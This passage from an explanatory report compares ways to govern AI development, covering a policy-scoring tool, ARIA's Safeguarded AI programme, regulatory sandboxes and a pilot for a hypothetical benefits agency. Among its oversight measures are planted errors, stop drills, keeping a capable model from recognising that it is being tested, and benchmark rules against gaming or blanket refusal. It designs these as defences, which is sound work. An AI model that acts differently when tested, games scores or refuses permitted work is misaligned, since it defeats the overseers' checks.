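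Together, the papers show that one small model can produce an internal warning under narrow conditions. That justifies more research, but it isn't a basis for choosing a development paradigm. A customer that uses a closed model through an API generally couldn't read the warning. A check outside the model can also catch an error that produces no internal warning, as when ordinary code recalculates a tenant's entitlement and gets a different amount.

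### Scoring proposals by their text

Most of the approaches to AI development policymakers must compare exist mainly on paper, so there is no system to test. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for comparing policy documents by scoring each one on five themes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy.

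The team divided the themes into 31 weighted criteria. Within safety and security, for example, testing counts for 25%, human oversight for 15% and independent audits for 10%. The team developed the criteria by drawing on 24 expert interviews and 91 policies. The experts found the numerical weights too abstract to criticise, so they mostly commented on whether the criteria made sense.

The software splits a document into overlapping passages of 200 words. A language model converts each passage and each criterion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software calculates how similar each passage's list is to each criterion's. The best-matching passage for each criterion determines the document's score on it.

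The main finding is that AI policies usually pursue several aims at once. The EU AI Act, for example, scored 61 on safety and security and 53 on national security. Of the 91 policies, 73 scored highest on the theme the team had filed them under. But the tool did not separate the two security themes well. The 20 policies filed under safety and security averaged 53.3 on that theme and 54.7 on national security. The team also applied the tool to 883 other American documents and found similar overlaps.

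Commercial chatbots gave more extreme scores than the tool. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, the tool gave 50 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy, while Gemini 3 Pro gave 100 and 2.5. Carvão and colleagues think the chatbots overlook secondary aims. They may be right, but they also acknowledge that their own method can push scores towards the middle. Scores from human experts would help settle which are more accurate. The team spot-checked some classifications by hand, but the paper's main text includes no measure of agreement between human raters.

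The tool measures what a policy discusses and doesn't distinguish requirements from exemptions. A bill that abolished independent audits could therefore score as well on audits as one that required them. The team says the scores don't measure effectiveness. Several experts warned that a policy's effects depend on funding and enforcement, and one suggested adding enforcement to every theme.

### Scoring a development approach

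The tool's structure could still be useful for comparing ways of building AI. It has explicit criteria and published weights that users can change, and it links each score to a passage that they can check. But the criteria would have to be different, and people would have to score evidence instead of wording. A reasonable set for the benefits agency might be:

| Criterion | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
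| Control | Can a named overseer find, correct and stop errors in the time allowed? | Silent errors, share of cases flagged, tests of stopping the system |
| Performance | How many decisions are right? | A sample that experienced staff decide again |
| Cost | What would developers and deployers have to pay? | Computing bills, staff time, delays to claimants |
| Feasibility | Can someone build it, and would developers adopt it? | A working system, interest from buyers, legal requirements |

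Cost and feasibility matter as much as control because they affect how many developers adopt an approach. In a hypothetical example, one design prevents 90% of silent errors but only 5% of developers use it, while another prevents 30% and 80% of developers use it. If developers have similar numbers of silent errors, the first design prevents 4.5% of them across the industry and the second prevents 24%. The first design would still score higher if only control were measured.

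On these criteria, raters should treat the control score of LawZero's predictor as provisional because it has not been tested. A gate that holds refusals for approval scores well on feasibility but worse on cost, because it takes up caseworkers' time. A single total would hide this difference.

At least two people should score each proposal independently and report how much more often they agree than they would by chance. If two raters each call 90% of proposals feasible at random, they will agree about 82% of the time without a shared standard. Where raters disagree, their reasons are probably more useful than their average score.

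### When developers aim for the score

Once a score affects sales or regulation, developers have a reason to improve the score without improving the system. A developer could flag every difficult case to avoid silent errors, or train a robot on the published scenarios. A policy writer could raise a document's score with a single well-written passage on audits, because the tool uses only the best match for each criterion. One expert Carvão and colleagues interviewed also worried that long lists of criteria would encourage too much intervention.

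*EmbodiedGovBench* includes several safeguards against developers gaming the results. About a fifth of its scenarios are dilemmas in which no action satisfies every rule, such as when two policies contradict each other, so a perfect score is supposed to be out of reach. The scoring rules are meant to prevent a robot from doing well by refusing everything, and developers must report which areas they tested along with the score. The benchmark can also generate random scenarios, which are harder to memorise than a fixed set. The researchers plan to have outside experts check the policy tables, and they accept that gaming could still happen.

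For silent errors, the best protection is to take test cases from real work after the system has decided them. The agency could draw a random sample of unflagged claims each month and have experienced staff decide them again. The supplier wouldn't know which claims the staff would check, so the surest way to improve the result would be to make fewer silent errors or flag more claims. The agency would see the extra flags in its caseworkers' workload.

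## Piloting a development approach

The benefits agency can audit how a system handles real claims only once the system is handling some. It therefore has to try an approach in ordinary work before it knows how governable the resulting system will be. A pilot, here meaning a limited, reversible trial whose result can change a decision, lets it do so without committing the whole agency to the approach.

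Many trials called pilots don't meet this definition. The agency can't reverse the trial if it has already dismissed the caseworkers who would take over. If it signed a five-year contract before the trial, the result will have little effect on what it does.

A pilot also differs from a demonstration, which shows that something can work, usually in conditions its builders chose. For example, a supplier might process twenty tidy claims in front of the agency's managers, who would learn that the system can read a payslip, but not whether caseworkers would still be checking its work after three months. A demonstration takes little time or money and can rule out approaches that aren't worth piloting. But much of the evidence for more governable designs, such as Sohail and Haider's 25 office tasks, is closer to a demonstration than a pilot.

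### Why claimants should help design the trial

Gianni, Lehtinen and Nieminen (2022), in *Governance of Responsible AI*, argue that people who live with an AI system should help decide its purpose. They object that ethics guidelines rely on a well-informed person applying universal principles anywhere, while real settings involve unequal power, conflicting interests and constant change. National AI strategies set economic and political goals but rarely explain how citizens could help choose them. The paper's alternative, "democratic experimentation", draws on the American pragmatist philosophers John Dewey and George Herbert Mead.

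Dewey thought of a policy as a hypothesis. People notice a problem, try a remedy, watch what happens, and then revise the remedy and sometimes the aim. He thought ordinary people had to take part because the person wearing a shoe knows where it pinches, even if only a shoemaker can mend it. An error rate wouldn't show that refusal letters always arrive on a Friday, when nobody answers the agency's phone, but a claimant might point it out.

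At the agency, claimants and caseworkers would help choose the measures before the trial started, instead of filling in a survey afterwards. This could produce better information and would give the people who bear the risk some say over it.

A tenant who needs rent money doesn't participate freely in a pilot. A claimants' panel can also become a formality if the agency can ignore it. These are good reasons to limit pilots to cases where the agency can repair any harm, and to give the panel real power, such as the right to trigger a review. There is little evidence about how well any of this works. Gianni and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of no pilots or empirical evidence on existing proposals for putting AI ethics into practice.

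### Choosing a setting

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) offers criteria for deciding which AI agents a community could govern. Under its scheme, people affected by an agent regularly spend a special currency to support or oppose its continued operation, and the result determines how much computing power the agent gets. The scheme rewards broad support by adding up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squaring the total. Five supporters who give 4 each produce a score of 100, while one objector who gives 36 produces a score of 36. The agent would run even though the objector spent more than the supporters combined.

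The paper is an unreviewed preprint that reports no trial of the scheme, but its criteria are also useful for choosing where to run a pilot. A suitable agent has an identifiable community, effects that matter but that people can reverse, and outcomes that somebody can credibly attest. Its work should depend on how much computing it gets, and people should really disagree about whether it should run. It should also operate repeatedly, in a community with the standing to authorise it. Chandra and colleagues rate eight candidates on five of these criteria:

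| Candidate | Identifiable community | Reversible | Depends on computing | Disputed | Attestable | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocating city or power-grid resources | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Managing an online collective's treasury | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Sharing scientific computing or an automated laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Strong |
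| Maintaining shared open-source software | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Controlling environmental equipment or infrastructure | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Medium |
| Moderating a community's content | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Medium |
| Delivering public services, such as benefits | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Medium |
| Running a member-owned business | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Medium |

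Four kinds of agent are unsuitable for a pilot. Consumer chatbots have no bounded community, and a personal assistant serves one person, so there is nothing to decide collectively. Weapons can do irreversible harm, and trading agents that compete against everyone else have no legitimate electorate.

The computing criterion matters only because the scheme controls agents through their computing budget, so a pilot can ignore it. Benefits work would probably still rate as medium, since its other four marks match those for infrastructure. The agency can't undo an eviction, even if it later repays the tenant. It can use a log to confirm that a refusal letter went out, but someone has to decide the claim again to find out whether the refusal was wrong. The agency can improve its marks on both points by keeping tenants at risk of eviction out of the trial and by paying for audits.

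### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The main real-world example is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its first plan, set out in a "thesis" of the same name by Dalrymple (2024), was to use leading AI models to build a gatekeeper that would let an AI system operate only if it had the kind of proof that guaranteed safe AI requires.

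Dalrymple's plan combined a demonstration with a pilot. By the end, he wanted a proof of concept in at least one narrow field, where AI would beat existing operations on performance and robustness. The machine-learning team could meet its target in simulation, but the applications teams had the harder target of getting an organisation to maintain a working deployment. He included that target because he expected sceptics to say that nobody would use a provably safe system when ordinary AI was available.

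The possible fields included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, planning clinical trials and allocating mobile phone signals. He looked for problems that came in many sizes, that scientists already understood in principle, and that people already handled with costly or approximate methods. An existing method gives a trial a baseline for comparison. He also warned that a model of crime or social outcomes can contain hidden bias even when it is fully transparent, which is a reason for caution at a benefits agency.

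The larger hope was for a political agreement among the leading players to use very capable AI only with such guarantees. In Dalrymple's simplified model, they might agree if the route took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of unconstrained AI's economic value along the way.

ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for a first phase of applications and planned a second worth £8.4 million. Nine teams received funding. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of the projects. One aimed to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid, using a type of reinforcement learning that the industry had not adopted because it lacked safety guarantees. The other aimed to check AI that automates business processes and to calculate limits on how often it would fail.

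ARIA advertised a single £18 million grant for the machine-learning work, nearly a third of the whole budget, but stopped the competition shortly before the 1 October 2025 deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have chosen no winner.

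ARIA then cancelled the second phase of trials in physical systems, though it let the existing projects finish. The trials were supposed to show a much safer way to deploy AI than an open chatbot. ARIA said rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, published a second thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says the course changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The £18 million went to open-source tools that help AI agents produce software and models with mathematical proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million. Under ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* call, teams work in eight-week sprints and a central "red team" attacks what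 they build.

The staging made it cheap for ARIA to change its mind, because it had spent money on proposals but hadn't awarded the £18 million. Its reasons, however, came from outside the trials. The first-phase projects were still running when ARIA cancelled the next phase, so their final results can't have informed the decision. It was valuable that ARIA could correct course, but the pilot didn't settle whether the approach works.

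The programme's question has also changed somewhat. The first thesis was about whether organisations would trust an AI system behind a gatekeeper, while the second is mostly about whether AI can help people prove that software is secure. The two questions overlap because one of the new projects' aims is to contain AI agents, but verifying a component on a phone gives little evidence about whether an office can govern the AI it uses.

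### What ARIA's teams have shown in use

Ammann's best evidence from real equipment predates the programme. In an American military research project called HACMS, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter that could carry a crew. This supports the claim that proofs can protect narrow software, but it doesn't show that AI can reduce the work of producing such proofs enough to make them practical for large systems, which ARIA is now testing.

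One of the original trials, on pharmaceutical supply chains, has made some progress. Its team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. HASH's chief executive, Vilkinsons (2026), writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the company is developing, testing and deploying tools with industrial partners. But neither he nor ARIA reports a measured result, such as fewer late deliveries or a safety guarantee that held up in daily work. Vilkinsons was looking for more partners when he wrote, so he had a strong reason to report such a result. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so results may still come.

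### Trials under a regulator's eye

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises a time-limited trial of a new product under an agreed plan. The company gets advice on how the law applies, and the regulator sees the technology before it is widespread.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026, though the EU has since revised parts of the Act's timetable. Companies that follow their sandbox plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith avoid administrative fines, but they remain liable for harm to other people. The regulator can suspend a test if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce. At the end, the regulator writes an exit report, which becomes public only if the regulator and the company both agree. This is a weakness, because a company whose trial went badly has little reason to agree. Regulators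 must also publish annual reports or summaries of them, but the first is not due until a year after a sandbox opens, so lessons from the Act's sandboxes will take time to appear.

An older sandbox run by Norway's data protection authority examined a case similar to the benefits agency's. The country's welfare administration wanted a model to predict which people on sick leave would still need help some weeks later, so that caseworkers could skip unnecessary meetings. The regulator concluded that the law allowed the administration to use such a model to support its decisions. It was less certain that the law allowed the administration to build one from past claimants' data, a problem that a demonstration of the model's accuracy would not have raised.

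Sandboxes are good at finding legal gaps but less good at comparing approaches, because companies usually bring one product each and regulators don't assign cases at random. An agency that wants to know which of two systems is easier to govern has to design that comparison itself.

### A pilot for the benefits agency

Suppose the agency is choosing between two systems. The narrow one is the modular option, which sends any letter it can't read to a caseworker. The general one is the agent that runs on another company's closed model. Both can send payments automatically, but a caseworker must approve every refusal.

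For the first month, both systems process the same claims while caseworkers decide them as usual. This compares the software fairly and affects nobody. It can't show whether caseworkers will start to approve whatever appears on the screen, so a live stage follows. For six months, the agency randomly splits a tenth of its claims, 1,800 in all, into three groups of 600, one for each system and one for caseworkers without AI. It excludes tenants facing eviction and promises not to reclaim overpayments caused by the trial. Any claimant can ask for a caseworker.

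To measure the pilot's results, experienced staff decide all 1,800 claims again without seeing the original decisions. At half an hour each, this takes 900 hours, or one person's full-time work for the six months. The agency counts silent errors, errors that caseworkers corrected, claims that the software passed to staff, and days until payment. The claimants' panel adds its own measure, perhaps how long it takes to reach someone who can explain a refusal.

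A pilot of this size could detect a large difference but might miss a small one. If the true silent-error rates were 5% and 2%, checking 600 claims from each system would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Telling 2% from 1% with the same reliability would take about 2,300 claims from each system, so a pilot that finds no difference wouldn't show that the systems are equal.

A team independent of the agency and both suppliers, such as the national audit office, gets the logs and the exact version of each model, and can run its own test claims. The suppliers can ask the team to remove trade secrets from its report, but not unwelcome findings. They agree not to change the models during the live stage. If a supplier must change one, for instance to fix a security fault, the count for that system starts again.

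The independent team plants errors by adding altered copies of old claims, with no real tenant behind them. Some test the software, for example with a weekly wage in a box meant for monthly pay. Others test the caseworkers by replacing a correct recommendation with a wrong one to see whether they notice. Staff know that the team does this but not which claims it has altered. Each system gets 60 wrong recommendations. If caseworkers caught 54 of them, the true share of such errors they catch would probably be between 80% and 95%. Using old claims also makes it harder for a capable model to recognise that it is being tested.

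In the fourth month, the team runs a stop drill. One morning, without warning, it tells the duty manager to stop both systems for a week. It records how long the systems take to stop, how many letters go out after the order, and whether caseworkers can find and finish the half-processed claims.

**When to end the trial**

Chandra and colleagues recommend a pause and a review instead of an instant kill switch, partly because people could abuse a switch. At the agency, it makes more sense to stop new decisions at once and review afterwards, since caseworkers can take on a tenth of the claims. This should happen if a refusal goes out without approval, or if a system makes seven silent errors in its first 100 claims, because a system with a true silent error rate of 2% would make seven or more less than 1% of the time. Otherwise the trial ends on a fixed date, and every claim goes back to caseworkers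 unless the agency decides to continue.

Before the trial starts, the agency should publish which results would count against each system. The main governance argument for the narrow system is that people can spot its mistakes more easily. If caseworkers catch about as many planted errors with the general agent, that argument has failed at this agency, as far as the trial can show. The narrow system would also fail in practice if it passed most of its claims to staff, because the backlog would barely shrink.

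The general agent would lose if reviewers missed more of its wrong decisions than the other system's, even if it made fewer overall. It would also lose if its supplier wouldn't keep the model fixed for six months, because nobody could then say which model had passed. The agency should buy neither system if caseworkers working alone did at least as well.

### What a small trial misses

The most serious objection to piloting is that some of the worst effects appear only at scale. Suppose a system makes a particular grave mistake once in 2,000 claims. A pilot of 600 claims would have about a 74% chance of containing no such mistake, but a full year of 36,000 claims would contain about 18.

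The stop drill has the same problem. The agency could pass it in the pilot and be unable to stop the system two years later. Each system in the pilot handles about five claims a working day, so stopping one for a week leaves about 25 claims, which a few caseworkers could process by hand alongside their other work. If one system handled every claim, a week's stop would leave about 700, or some 350 hours of work.

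Entrenchment is even harder to test, because a pilot is designed to be reversible. During the trial, nobody has lost their job, no other software depends on the system, and the supplier behaves especially well because it wants the contract. Collingridge's dilemma therefore applies to pilots too, because the easier a trial is to reverse, the less it shows about a technology that people can't easily give up.

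The usual reply is to expand in stages, for example from a tenth of claims to a quarter, then half, then all. Each stage is a new pilot with its own audits, planted errors and stop drill. Chandra and colleagues' scheme requires more support to start an agent than to keep it running, and the agency could similarly set a higher standard for expanding a system than for keeping it at its current size. It should also keep its caseworkers' posts until the system has passed the drill at the next stage. Keeping the posts removes much of the early saving, which is probably why managers will be tempted to skip this step.

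Staged expansion can become a ratchet, where each step looks small and nobody ever decides on the whole. It also reveals little about what happens when many offices depend on one supplier, unless the offices adopt the system at different times and some stay out for comparison. Staged expansion is also slow, and plans in this field go out of date quickly. Dalrymple's assumptions about AI progress held for less than two years, so the model the agency tests at the half-way stage may differ from the one it started with, and the agency would have to repeat the planted errors after each change.

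Even so, the stages warn the agency while it can still act. If one system handles half the claims, stopping it for a week would leave about 180 hours of work, nearly a full week's work for five caseworkers. If the agency can't find those five people, it has already expanded too far.
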